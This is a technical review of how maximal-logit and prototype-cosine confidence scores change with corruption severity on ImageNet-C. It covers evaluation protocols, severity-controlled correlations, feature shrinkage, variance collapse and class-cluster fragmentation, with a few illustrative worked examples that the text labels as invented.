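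One has to define "accuracy loss" as either the error rate under corruption or its increase over the clean error rate. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for JPEG compression, ResNet-50 had a lower error rate than AlexNet (77% of AlexNet's) but a larger increase over its clean error rate (132% of AlexNet's increase). The increase is the more natural comparison for a score's drop from its clean value.

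Accuracy has another drawback as a reference for testing the maximal logit, because the same logits determine both the score and the predicted label. The accuracy of a second network with different training, such as the AlexNet baseline in ImageNet-C, is a more independent measure of how hard the images are.

PSNR and SSIM need no labels or classifier, but they require the clean original and don't account for where the object is. Another option is to compare the features of the clean and corrupted images. At severity 5, the Mannheim team found that the average cosine similarity between their CLIP features ranged from 0.59 under Gaussian noise to 0.81 under patch masking. This comparison also requires the clean original, whereas the maximal prototype cosine compares an image's features with class averages.

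A more direct way to measure distributional difference is to train a second classifier to tell training images from test images. If it is trained on equal numbers of both, and p is the probability it assigns to an image being a test image, then p/(1 − p) estimates how many times as common such an image is in the test distribution as in the training distribution. The classifier's AUROC on held-out images summarises the difference. All versions of a photograph must be on the same side of the split between fitting and evaluation, or the classifier may recognise the scene instead of the corruption. Clean validation images should go through the same procedure, because they too may differ slightly from the training set.

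Such a classifier measures how detectable a shift is, not necessarily how harmful. For example, it could identify every corrupted file from a faint compression pattern. Detectability can also reach its maximum before severity does. In *SwordBench*, simple linear detectors trained on 500 pairs of clean and corrupted images recognised shot noise and glass blur with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 1.00, so harsher versions could not raise the score.

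In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) varied the severity of a shift continuously instead of in fixed levels. They trained a small add-on to an image generator for each combination of an ImageNet class and a shift such as snow or cartoon style. A number called the scale controls how strongly the add-on changes the picture, so light snowfall can gradually become deep snow while the scene keeps much of its structure. The benchmark covers 14 shifts and 100 classes.

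A continuous scale let Dünkel and colleagues define an image's failure point as the smallest scale at which a classifier mislabels it. Failures accumulated gradually under snow, but most failures under cartoon style occurred around scale 1.5, possibly because classifiers began to choose the ImageNet class "comic book". An average over all scales would hide that difference. It would also hide changes in ranking, such as under the painting shift, where one transformer network did better than its rivals at low scales and worse at high ones.

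The same idea works for confidence scores. For each photograph, one can record the first level at which its score drops below an alarm threshold and compare that with the first level at which the classifier fails. This shows whether the alarm comes before the failure, which is arguably more useful to know than any correlation.

Generated shifts can destroy the class at strong settings, so Dünkel and colleagues had to filter out images that no longer showed it. They also warn that biases in the generator's training data prevent them from attributing every failure to the intended shift. The scale sets only the strength of the add-on, so a snow shift at 1.5 is not necessarily as severe as a cartoon shift at 1.5.

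The raw maximal logit is unsuitable for comparing networks under any of these measures, because doubling all of a network's logits doubles the score without changing any prediction. Subtracting the score's mean on clean data and dividing by its standard deviation on that data puts two networks on a common scale, but a drop of one standard deviation may still correspond to different amounts of damage in each.

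### Correlations that severity creates

A common way to test a score is to calculate its average and the error rate for every combination of corruption and severity level, then correlate the two. The correlation can be strong even if the score doesn't indicate which corruptions do more harm, because harsher corruption usually lowers scores and raises error rates.

To remove this shared trend, subtract from each value the average for its level. If x(c, s) is the mean score for corruption c at severity s, the adjusted value is

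x(c, s) − (average of x over all corruptions at severity s)

One adjusts the error rates in the same way and correlates the two sets of adjusted values. This severity-controlled correlation measures whether, among corruptions at the same nominal severity level, those with lower scores also cause more errors.

The Mannheim study's figures for 50 conditions, ten corruptions at five severity levels each, show how much the adjustment can matter. The correlation between PSNR and the classifier's accuracy is 0.46, but subtracting the level averages changes it to −0.14. The positive correlation came almost entirely from both quantities falling with severity. The cosine similarity between clean and corrupted CLIP features has a correlation with accuracy of 0.97 before the adjustment and 0.93 after it, which is less surprising given that the classifier bases its predictions on those features.

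A score that fails the controlled test can still be useful. An operator who is only worried about a lens drifting out of focus doesn't need the score to rank blur against fog. For that purpose, it is better to analyse defocus blur alone, or to subtract each corruption's average so that only changes within a corruption remain. The raw and controlled correlations measure different things, so it seems best to publish both.

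Pooling the corruption types can mislead even without an error rate. Suppose the mean score falls by 1 point per level for 12 of the 15 types and rises by 1 point per level for the other three. The pooled average then falls linearly by 0.6 points per level, but an operator whose images have one of those three corruptions would see the score rise as the images got worse.

### How many independent tests ImageNet-C contains

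The 3.75 million corrupted images in ImageNet-C are not independent, because they all come from the same 50,000 photographs and 15 algorithms. The five severity levels of one corruption are especially closely related. A network that performs well on pixelation at severity 3 will probably perform well at severities 2 and 4 too. A calculation that treats the images as independent will therefore find almost any difference statistically significant.

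When n values fall into groups of m with a correlation of ρ within each group, they estimate an average about as precisely as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent values would. By this standard formula, 75 conditions in groups of five with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. Treating all 75 as independent would make the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be.

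Resampling whole corruption families, each consisting of one type with all five of its levels, avoids this mistake:

1. Draw 15 types at random from the 15, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every level of each type drawn, and recalculate the level averages and the correlation.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

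If the interval for a severity-controlled correlation runs from −0.9 to 0.1, the result depends heavily on which corruptions the benchmark includes, no matter how many images it has.

Even 15 may overstate the number of independent corruption types, because Gaussian, shot and impulse noise are so similar. Resampling the four broad groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) would be stricter, but four units are too few for a reliable interval. A reasonable substitute is to leave out one group at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds. If the claim extends to other networks, the test also needs several networks, because resampling corruptions doesn't show how much the result varies between classifiers.

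### Clean and corrupted files that differ in other ways

Comparing a clean photograph with a corrupted one measures the effect of the corruption only if the two are otherwise the same, and image files often aren't. ImageNet-C's corrupted images went through an extra round of JPEG compression, which can change accuracy significantly. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore lists 18 corruptions twice, once as applied in memory and once as read from the released files.

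Cropping causes a similar problem. ImageNet preprocessing commonly resizes a photograph to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224. If the corrupted files are already 224 pixels wide and the software repeats both steps, it enlarges them by 14% and cuts off their edges. The score may then change because the object looks bigger. This kind of mismatch affects the change in score from clean images to severity 1 and every AUROC against clean images. It matters less for changes between severities 1 and 5, because all those files were processed the same way.

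A proper severity 0 consists of clean photographs that have gone through the same resizing, cropping and compression as their corrupted copies. Making it requires knowing which original each copy came from. In LAION-C, for instance, Li and colleagues resized the images to 256 pixels and cropped them to 224, and every filename can be traced to its original ImageNet photograph.

The test also requires reading the benchmark's code, because two versions may not be equivalent. The yamle library adapts the original ImageNet-C code but allows other image sizes and implements motion blur differently, so images made with it may not match the released files. The way the code handles randomness also needs checking. The Mannheim team fixed a software setting that would otherwise have given each image different random masks on every run.

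### A short protocol

1. Choose the claim to test and the statistic that would refute it before looking at any results. Use the four extra ImageNet-C corruptions for tuning.
2. Prepare severity 0 with the same crop, size and compression as the corrupted files, and look at a few matched sets by eye.
3. Compute both scores, the predicted label and the feature norm from one pass of the same network over all versions. Build the class prototypes from clean training images only.
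4. Plot the mean score against severity for each corruption type separately, with the paired differences from severity 0.
5. Report the AUROC of severity 0 against each level and between neighbouring levels.
6. Choose at least one measure of damage besides the level number, preferably the accuracy of a second network, and compare conditions in which the mean scores are similar.
7. Give the correlation between score and error both before and after subtracting the level averages.
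8. Calculate intervals by resampling whole corruption types, then repeat the analysis without each of the four groups in turn and on at least one other network.

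## How and why the scores change on ImageNet-C as severity rises

No published study seems to plot both the maximal logit and the maximal prototype cosine against severity on ImageNet-C. Several studies have measured related quantities, mainly the features of corrupted images and the softmax confidence of classifiers on them. Their results make it likely that both scores fall on average as a corruption gets harsher, but also give reason to expect exceptions, particularly under noise. Anyone who needs the curves for a particular network will therefore have to measure them.

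### How far corruption moves the features

*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest measurement to the prototype cosine. They computed the cosine similarity between a ResNet-50's features for clean photographs and for copies with Gaussian noise. The average similarity fell as severity rose from 1 to 5, but they plotted this only for Gaussian noise.

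Benz and colleagues attributed the fall to batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using means and variances stored during training. Noise changes the actual means and variances, so the stored ones no longer match them. Re-estimating them from 32 corrupted images brought the features closer to the clean ones at every severity level. It also raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7% without retraining. The curve therefore depends partly on the stored statistics, so two copies of a network that differ only in those statistics could give different curves on the same images.

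*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) covers far more corruptions. It compares the means and variances of ResNet-50 features on clean images with those on 95 corrupted versions of the dataset, including the four extra corruption types. The differences generally grew with severity and were largest in the first and final layers. The final layers matter most here because they produce z.

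A corrupted image's similarity to its own clean version limits how much its similarity to the nearest class prototype can change, but doesn't determine that change. If a corruption turns z by some angle, the angle between z and its nearest prototype can grow or shrink by at most that much. Suppose a clean image lies 40 degrees from its nearest prototype (a cosine of 0.77). After a turn of 30 degrees, the nearest prototype could be 10 to 70 degrees away, so the maximal prototype cosine could be anywhere from 0.98 down to 0.34. The measurements by Benz and colleagues show that stronger noise turns the features further, but not whether it turns them away from the prototypes.

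Fröhling's bachelor's thesis at the University of Bamberg, *An Empirical Analysis of the Embedding Space of the DINOv2 Vision Transformer* (2026), studies something closer to class prototypes. DINOv2 is a network that Meta trained on a large image collection without labels. Fröhling used its smallest version, which represents each image as 384 numbers. For each of 200 ImageNet classes, he compared the mean feature vector of the clean validation images with the mean for the same class in other datasets, including all 95 versions of ImageNet-C.

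The table gives two of his measures. The first is distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the shifted class mean and the clean class mean. The second is the share of the 384 features in which the shifted class mean lies closer to the clean class mean than the average over all classes does. The accuracy figures are for the linear classifier published with DINOv2, which also uses features from individual patches of the image.

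| Images | Distance from clean class mean | Features closer than the overall average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 194 | 77% | 74% |
| Severity 2 | 261 | 70% | 67% |
| Severity 3 | 318 | 65% | 60% |
| Severity 4 | 391 | 59% | 50% |
| Severity 5 | 478 | 52% | 37% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 419 | 56% | 41% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs, most typical images) | 235 | 72% | 83% |

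All three columns change steadily with severity. By severity 5, the corrupted class mean is closer than the overall average in barely half of the features. On average across corruptions, a class's features have therefore become much less distinct from those of other classes.

However, the distance from the clean mean doesn't always predict accuracy. ImageNet-C at severity 1 has a smaller distance than ImageNet-V2 but lower accuracy. One likely reason is that ImageNet-C contains the same photographs as the clean set, whereas ImageNet-V2 contains different ones, with only ten per class, so some of ImageNet-V2's distance must come from the choice of photographs. Class means also don't show movement that differs from image to image, since opposite movements cancel out.

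Noise and blur moved DINOv2's features more than the weather and digital corruptions did, although types within the same group varied widely. The effect also grew unevenly between severity levels. Elastic transformation, for example, had a much larger effect at severity 5 than expected from its lower levels. These comparisons use nominal levels, and *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* cautions that the same level is not equally difficult across corruption types.

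*Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* examines whether corruptions that move features further also cause more errors. It measures how far features drift through the layers of a ViT-B/16, a transformer network, in all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. The correlation between drift and error rate was 0.78. Among corruptions at the same severity, it was between 0.52 and 0.69, so the relationship does not exist only because both rise with severity. But the 95% interval for the severity-controlled correlation was wide, from 0.19 to 0.77.

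### What happens to softmax confidence

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on increasingly shifted data, including ImageNet-C. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, got worse as the shift grew. Confidence can therefore fall as severity rises and still be far too high for the model's accuracy.

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares ImageNet-C corruptions with subtype shift, in which a ResNet-50 trained on broad classes is tested on unfamiliar members of them, such as a new breed of dog. It interpolates along each corruption's severity curve to find the severity that lowers accuracy as much as subtype shift does. At equal accuracy loss, corruption lowered average confidence by 17.3 percentage points and subtype shift by 9.9. ResNet-50's confidence evidently falls more in response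 to visible damage than to a less visible change that causes just as many errors.

The probabilities also spread over more classes. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested CLIP and two similar networks, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, on Gaussian noise, motion blur and JPEG compression. Each network output a set of candidate classes large enough to contain the correct one 90% of the time under normal conditions. The method adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability passes a threshold, so flatter probabilities produce larger sets.

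Under Gaussian noise at severity 5, the average set contained between 146 and 271 classes, depending on the network, but even these sets often left out the correct class. Averaged over the three corruptions, the share of sets containing the correct class fell from 90.5% at severity 1 to 86.6% at severity 5 for CLIP, and from 88.5% to 70.0% for SigLIP. For SigLIP under Gaussian noise at severity 5, the share was only 53%.

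Results about softmax probabilities apply only loosely to the maximal logit. The largest probability depends on the gaps between logits, so it can fall when other logits rise and the largest stays the same. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the maximal logit but none of the probabilities. Explaining the maximal logit and cosine similarity requires looking at the length and direction of the feature vector.

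### Why later features shrink

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the length. The paper reports that as images become less like a network's training data, its predictions often approach a single constant output. This output tends to be close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input, which the paper calls the optimal constant solution. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, this solution gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training set. With 1,000 equally common classes, each would receive a probability of 0.1%.

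They tested this on eight datasets by their count. The image classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, product photographs of office and household objects, and two groups of living and non-living things. The test images were corrupted copies (CIFAR-10-C), artistic renditions and sketches (ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch), other styles of picture, and unfamiliar subclasses. Two other image datasets were used for numerical predictions about skin lesions and people's ages, and one dataset consisted of Amazon reviews.

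To measure shift, Kang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on features from a separate ResNet-18 to tell training images from test images. Their shift score is the average probability this classifier assigns to test images being from the test set. It is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly. They compared this score with the distance between the network's predictions and the constant solution. For classification networks, they measured this distance with KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Predictions generally moved closer to the constant solution as the shift score rose.

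Training images produce features that lie mostly in the few directions to which the next layer's weights respond strongly. Unfamiliar images produce features that lie partly outside those directions, so the layer passes on less of them. Suppose a layer passes on only the first component of a two-dimensional feature vector. The vectors (10, 0) and (6, 8) both have length 10, but the layer's outputs have lengths 10 and 6, so a difference in direction has become a difference in length. These losses multiply across layers. If three layers in a row each passed on 60% of the length, only 22% would remain.

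As the signal from the image shrinks, the constants that each layer adds make up more of the output. Kang and colleagues computed their networks' output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, which leaves only these constants, and the result closely matched the optimal constant solution. They also measured the shrinkage on rotated handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 images with increasing noise. In the later layers, the squared length of the features after multiplication by the weights fell consistently as rotation or noise increased, with larger drops in deeper layers.

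Kang and colleagues repeated their analysis in an appendix with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, because small networks on small images might behave differently from ImageNet classifiers. They found the same trends on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R but did not use ImageNet-C. Networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or neither also behaved similarly in their tests on digits and CIFAR-10.

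Shrinkage affects the two scores differently. If the final feature vector z shrank without changing direction, every logit would approach its bias, so the maximal logit would approach the largest bias, but the prototype cosine would not change. If the signal disappeared in an earlier layer, z would approach a fixed vector determined by the constants from that layer onwards. Its direction would then change too, and all badly corrupted images would have nearly the same maximal prototype cosine, which might not be low.

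The shrinking signal also has some theoretical support. Kang and colleagues analysed deep two-class networks that have no bias terms and are trained by gradient descent in very small steps. If such a network is deep and wide enough, training makes each layer's weights respond almost entirely to a single direction. An input whose features miss that direction in any layer produces an output close to zero. Real classifiers are much less restricted, so the theorem shows how the shrinkage can arise but not how large it will be in a ResNet-50.

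The constant solution depends on what the network learned to predict. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for any fixed label is −3.5, so a network that reverts to these averages will decline. This network declined more often as noise increased. An ordinary classifier in the same setting almost never did, because its constant solution is a set of class frequencies.

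### Exceptions to the shrinkage

The first exception Kang and colleagues report is adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to make a classifier fail. On handwritten digits, these images had a higher shift score than ordinary test images, but their features were longer in every layer and the predictions were further from the constant solution. This is plausibly because the changes push the features towards directions that the weights respond to strongly. If so, the maximal logit could rise on an image that the network gets wrong.

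The other exception involves an ImageNet-C corruption, but the network estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces instead of classifying images. Gaussian blur shortened its internal feature vectors and moved its estimates towards the constant solution, as expected. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with black or white ones, lengthened the vectors and moved the estimates away from that solution. The network also predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

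If that is right, a corruption can shorten or lengthen features depending on whether it resembles something the network learned to detect. An ImageNet classifier has to recognise many textures, including fur, fabric and wire mesh, so there is no strong reason to expect every type of noise to shorten its features.

### High confidence far from the data

A well-known theorem seems to contradict the finding that predictions become more cautious. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* that softmax confidence approaches 100% along almost every straight line out from the origin. ReLU networks, which include ResNet-50, replace negative values with zero between layers. The proof has three main steps:

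1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. Multiply an image x by a growing number α. Beyond some point, αx stays in the same region, so the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, with v_k and a_k fixed.
3. The gaps between logits then grow in proportion to α, and softmax turns a large enough gap into a probability close to 1.

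The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v_k in any region, because the gap between their logits would then stay constant. With two classes and logits of 2α and α, the largest probability rises from 73% at α = 1 to 99.995% at α = 10.

Both results can hold because they concern different inputs. The theorem applies as α grows without limit, but pixel values in an image file only run from 0 to 255. Noise, blur and fog stay within this range, and reducing the contrast shrinks the differences between pixels. Kang and colleagues describe a tendency they observed on real and corrupted images, and their theorem covers only inputs of limited length. The networks in that theorem have no bias terms, so doubling the input doubles the output, and outputs can be small near the origin but large far from it.

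The theorem by Hein and colleagues is also about softmax confidence, and the other two scores can behave differently along the same line. If the logits are −α and −2α, softmax confidence again reaches 99.995% at α = 10, but the maximal logit has fallen to −10. Once the input stays in one region, the feature vector z is a constant plus a term proportional to α. As long as z keeps growing, its direction converges, so the maximal prototype cosine approaches a fixed value, which may be high or low.

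Even so, the theorem rules out any general guarantee that a ReLU network becomes less confident as inputs get farther from its training data. Experiments are needed to determine whether its confidence falls from severity 1 to severity 5.

### Why feature vectors turn away from the prototypes

CLIP scales every image's feature vector to length 1, so a corruption can change only the vector's direction. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) measured how much these vectors spread out within and between classes. The within-class variance is the average squared distance between an image's vector and the mean of its class. The between-class variance is the average squared distance between the class means and the overall mean. Both fell as severity rose for all 15 corruption types, a pattern the paper calls variance collapse.

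Across the clean set and the 75 corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the between-class variance and 0.86 with the within-class variance. Severity changes all three quantities, so the correlations would probably be lower among corruptions of the same severity.

To explain the collapse, Bao and colleagues use a simplified model with two equally common classes. Each image's feature vector, before scaling, has four separate parts:

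- a class part, which is μ for one class and −μ for the other;
- d_irr entries of random sign and size 1, which stand for irrelevant content such as the background;
- a corruption part sδ that is the same for every image, where s is the severity;
- d_noise entries of random sign and size s, which stand for the random effects of the corruption.

The squared length of the whole vector is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts:

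D = ‖μ‖² + d_irr + s²‖δ‖² + s²d_noise

Scaling the vector to length 1 divides every part by √D. With many images, the two variances are therefore

between-class variance = ‖μ‖² / D

within-class variance = (d_irr + s²d_noise) / D

The rest, s²‖δ‖² / D, belongs to the part shared by all images and contributes to neither variance. As s grows, the class part stays the same size but D increases, so the between-class variance must fall and the corruption takes up a growing share of the vector's fixed length.

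Bao and colleagues did not calculate the prototype cosine, but it follows from their model. Averaging the clean images of a class cancels the random signs and leaves a prototype that points along μ or −μ. The cosine between a corrupted image and its class prototype is then ‖μ‖ / √D, the square root of the between-class variance. The table uses ‖μ‖² = 4, d_irr = 4, ‖δ‖² = 1 and d_noise = 1.

| Quantity | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
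|---|---|---|---|
| D | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Between-class variance | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Within-class variance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shared part | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Maximal prototype cosine | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The within-class variance stays at 0.50 in this example because, by the theorem, it falls only when ‖δ‖ exceeds √(d_noise / d_irr) ‖μ‖, and here both equal 1. With a stronger shared corruption, ‖δ‖² = 4, the within-class variance falls from 0.50 to 0.38 and then 0.29, and the prototype cosine falls from 0.71 to 0.55 and then 0.38. Since real corruptions lowered both variances, Bao and colleagues infer that these corruptions have a large effect common to all images.

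The model explains why the prototype cosine would fall, but it doesn't account for misclassification by the nearest prototype. In the model, the class part never changes sign, so each image stays closer to its own class's prototype at every severity. In practice, corruption causes many errors, so it must also disturb the features that distinguish classes, and the cosine then need not fall steadily.

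### How class clusters break up

In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) studied how corruption changes the groups that images of the same class form in feature space. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 and took features from its last transformer layer for 200 test images, 20 per class. They linked images whose features lay within a certain cosine distance of each other and counted the connected groups. They repeated this for four corruption types from CIFAR-10-C at severities 1, 3 and 5.

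The table shows Gaussian noise, which had the largest effect, and fog, which had the smallest at severities 1 and 3. The last column gives the share of a class's images that belong to its largest group, averaged over the ten classes.

| Corruption | Severity | Accuracy | Groups | Share in largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95.8% | 33 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 88.7% | 58 | 0.69 |
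| Gaussian noise | 3 | 75.2% | 83 | 0.57 |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 68.3% | 128 | 0.37 |
| Fog | 1 | 95.2% | 30 | 0.88 |
| Fog | 3 | 92.2% | 34 | 0.83 |
| Fog | 5 | 75.8% | 94 | 0.53 |

Noise broke up the classes at every severity, while fog had almost no effect until severity 5. Motion blur and JPEG compression fell between noise and fog at severities 1 and 3, but at severity 5 their shares of 0.52 and 0.56 were close to fog's 0.53. If the prototype cosine follows the same pattern, it would stay nearly flat under fog at first and then fall steeply.

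Throughout the test, at least 92% of the images were in groups where their own class was the most common. Athreya and Rosen conclude that classes split into smaller groups rather than merging. That conclusion is weaker for severe noise, because only 200 images were divided into 128 groups. Many of those groups must contain a single image, whose class is automatically the most common in its group. The network also mislabels almost a third of the images at that severity, so many images must lie on the wrong side of a class boundary.

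Fragmentation can occur even when images become more similar to each other, as they did in the CLIP results. Athreya and Rosen choose their distance threshold by how well the groups match the true classes, so when the distances between classes shrink, the threshold has to shrink too or the classes would merge. If the distances within a class shrink less, many of its images are then too far apart to remain linked. In the worked example above, the between-class variance fell by half while the within-class variance stayed the same. The two findings also come from different networks, which may explain part of the difference.

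Architecture also matters. In a separate test, Athreya and Rosen set 10% of the pixels to black or white, which lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 62.0% for the ViT-B/16 and from 89.5% to 10.0% for a ResNet-50. Scores from these two networks are therefore unlikely to follow the same curve.

### How the maximum can stay high or rise

The class with the highest score can change as severity rises. An illustration by Benz and colleagues shows a corrupted photograph of a German shepherd that a network labels "beaver". The score for German shepherd may have fallen sharply, but the maximum is now the score for beaver. The maximum cannot fall by more than the score of the clean image's top class does, and it falls by less whenever another class replaces that class at the top.

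The DINOv2 measurements suggest that such switches are common at high severity. Fröhling also used the clean images to find the most similar other class for each class. On average, corruption at severity 4 moved a class's mean farther than the distance between the clean means of these two classes, but corruption at severity 3 did not. The shift need not be toward the most similar class, but with 1,000 classes there are many others it could be toward.

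An invented example shows how this can change the scores. Suppose a network has two features. One responds to dogs and the other to a fine grid, which helps the network recognise window screens. The prototype and weight vector of the dog class point along the first feature's axis, and those of the window screen class point along the second. Both weight vectors have length 1, and there are no biases. A clean photograph of a dog has features (6, 3), and each step of noise adds 3 to the grid feature.

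| Noise steps | Features | Cosine with clean version | Cosine with dog | Cosine with window screen | Maximal logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6, 3) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 6 |
| 1 | (6, 6) | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 6 |
| 2 | (6, 9) | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 9 |
| 3 | (6, 12) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 12 |

The similarity between the noisy photograph and its clean version falls at each step. The maximal prototype cosine falls from 0.89 to 0.71 and then returns to 0.89, because the photograph is now as similar to the window screen prototype as it originally was to the dog prototype. The maximal logit never falls, and it has doubled by the third step. An operator who saw only these two scores would have no reason to suspect the noisiest image.

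The images' feature vectors can also converge on a single vector. If that vector lies close to one prototype, the network will assign most badly corrupted images to the same class, and the maximal cosine may be high for all of them. The ResNet-50 result under black and white pixels may be an example. Its accuracy of 10.0% is exactly what a network would get by giving all 200 images in the balanced test set the same label. But guesses spread across the classes would also average 10%, and Athreya and Rosen do not report which labels the network chose.

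The drift can raise the prototype cosine even when the features favour no class. Suppose each feature vector is the sum of three orthogonal parts: one common to all images with squared length 4, one specific to the class with squared length 1, and one specific to the image with squared length 5. The image-specific parts average out, so the prototype is the sum of the common and class parts. A clean image then has a cosine of 0.71 with its prototype. If corruption removes everything except the common part, the cosine with every prototype is 0.89.

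In this example the image has lost all information about its class, yet its maximal prototype cosine has risen. Its maximal logit has fallen to zero if the weights respond only to the class part and the biases are zero. The reversion that Kang and colleagues describe could therefore lower the maximal logit while raising the maximal cosine. This risk is greatest for uncentred prototypes, because centring removes the common part.

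Noise is the corruption most likely to keep confidence too high, at least on small images. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) applied 19 corruptions to CIFAR-10 and compared average softmax confidence with accuracy. Confidence exceeded accuracy most under noise, by an average of 38 percentage points. Confidence may still have fallen under noise, but much less than accuracy did.

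To check whether class switching is hiding a fall in the original class's score, researchers can plot two curves for each corruption, one showing the maximal score at each severity and the other showing the score of the class that scored highest on the clean version of the same photograph. If the second curve falls while the first stays level, other classes are now scoring highest. If both stay level, the corruption has probably not yet weakened the network's evidence for the original class.

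## Whether a lower score means less similarity to the training data

A steady fall in both scores as corruption gets harsher doesn't show that they measure how closely an image resembles the training images. Harsher corruption also destroys the evidence for the image's class, so a score that measured only the strength of this evidence would fall too.

Recognisability here means the strength of that evidence, or how clearly an image supports one of the known classes. Noise and blur reduce both similarity and recognisability, so a falling curve on ImageNet-C fits both explanations equally well. Only images that are high in one and low in the other can show which explanation is right. For example, a crisp pencil drawing of a dog is easy to recognise but unlike anything in a training set of photographs. A photograph of a lawn with only a dog's tail in the corner looks like many training images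 but hardly supports the label "dog".

The prototype cosine initially seems the better measure of similarity, because a prototype is an average of training features, while the weight vectors used to compute the maximal logit need not resemble any image's features. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, the 1,000 weight vectors span at most 1,000 of the 2,048 dimensions of feature space, so z can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. An image could differ greatly from the training images in those directions and keep the same maximal logit, though its prototype cosine would usually fall.

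### The influence argument for the prototype cosine

A theoretical argument by Nguyen and colleagues supports reading the cosine to class prototypes as similarity. It starts from the definition in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021), which calls two inputs similar if a small training step that changes the network's output for one also changes its output for the other. The paper measures this similarity by the cosine between the two inputs' gradients, where an input's gradient lists how strongly each of the network's parameters affects its output. It compares gradients rather than just outputs because a network can produce the same output for different reasons.

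Nguyen and colleagues apply this definition to a classifier with C classes as follows:

1. They need a single output, so they use the KL divergence between the uniform distribution u, which gives every class a probability of 1/C, and the predicted probabilities p. It is zero when the network has no preference and grows as the network becomes more confident. Computing it doesn't require the true label.
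2. They consider only the final layer's weights. The gradient then consists of every entry of p − u multiplied by every entry of z, up to a sign that cancels later.
3. The cosine between two such gradients splits into two factors. For inputs with features z′ and z and probabilities p′ and p, the influence is cos(p′ − u, p − u) × cos(z′, z).
4. They take the prototype μ_k of the predicted class k as z′. At that point the probabilities are nearly one-hot, meaning that class k receives almost 100%. They observed this with DenseNet and ResNet networks and on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

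Substituting an exactly one-hot p′ gives

influence = (p_k − 1/C) / (√(1 − 1/C) √(‖p‖² − 1/C)) × cos(μ_k, z)

The formula in Nguyen and colleagues' paper lacks the two square roots, but their conclusion depends on the sign of the fraction, which this doesn't change. The fraction is positive whenever class k is the most probable and p is not uniform. They infer that influence and cosine are positively correlated, so a low cosine can indicate an OOD image.

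A positive fraction doesn't guarantee that the two rank images in the same order, because the fraction varies between images. The fraction depends on the direction of p − u but not on its length. If the probability outside class k is spread evenly over the other classes, the fraction equals 1 even when p_k is tiny. The table shows three invented images for a network with 1,000 classes.

| Image | Probabilities | Fraction | Cosine | Influence |
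|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog, one likely breed | 98%, rest even | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sharp dog, two equally likely breeds | 50% and 50% | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Severely blurred dog | 1%, rest even | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

By this measure, the typical training feature has more influence on the severely blurred dog than on the sharp dog of uncertain breed, although the sharp dog has the higher cosine similarity.

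The restriction to the final layer is a bigger limitation. Charpiat and colleagues use the gradients of all parameters, and they proved that in a network without shared weights, a similarity of 1 means that every activation that affects the output is the same for both inputs. In convolutional networks, which reuse each weight across the whole image, only certain averages over positions have to match. With the final layer's weights alone, an influence of 1 requires only that the two feature vectors point in the same direction and that p′ − u and p − u point in the same direction. The activations in earlier layers can be completely different.

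Leaving out the biases also makes the second factor, cos(z′, z), independent of the feature norm, although the norm can still affect the first factor through the probabilities. Including the biases would append a 1 to each feature vector, so z and 2z would no longer point in exactly the same direction. The derivation therefore supports only the claim that the cosine indicates similarity to a typical training image with respect to the final layer's weights.

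### Uncertain labels and unusual features

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect reading of z or the logits would not reveal whether an image comes from a different distribution. Logits indicate whether the network is uncertain about which known label to assign, and distances between features indicate whether the image produced unusual features. An image can come from a different distribution even when the network is confident in its label and the features are ordinary.

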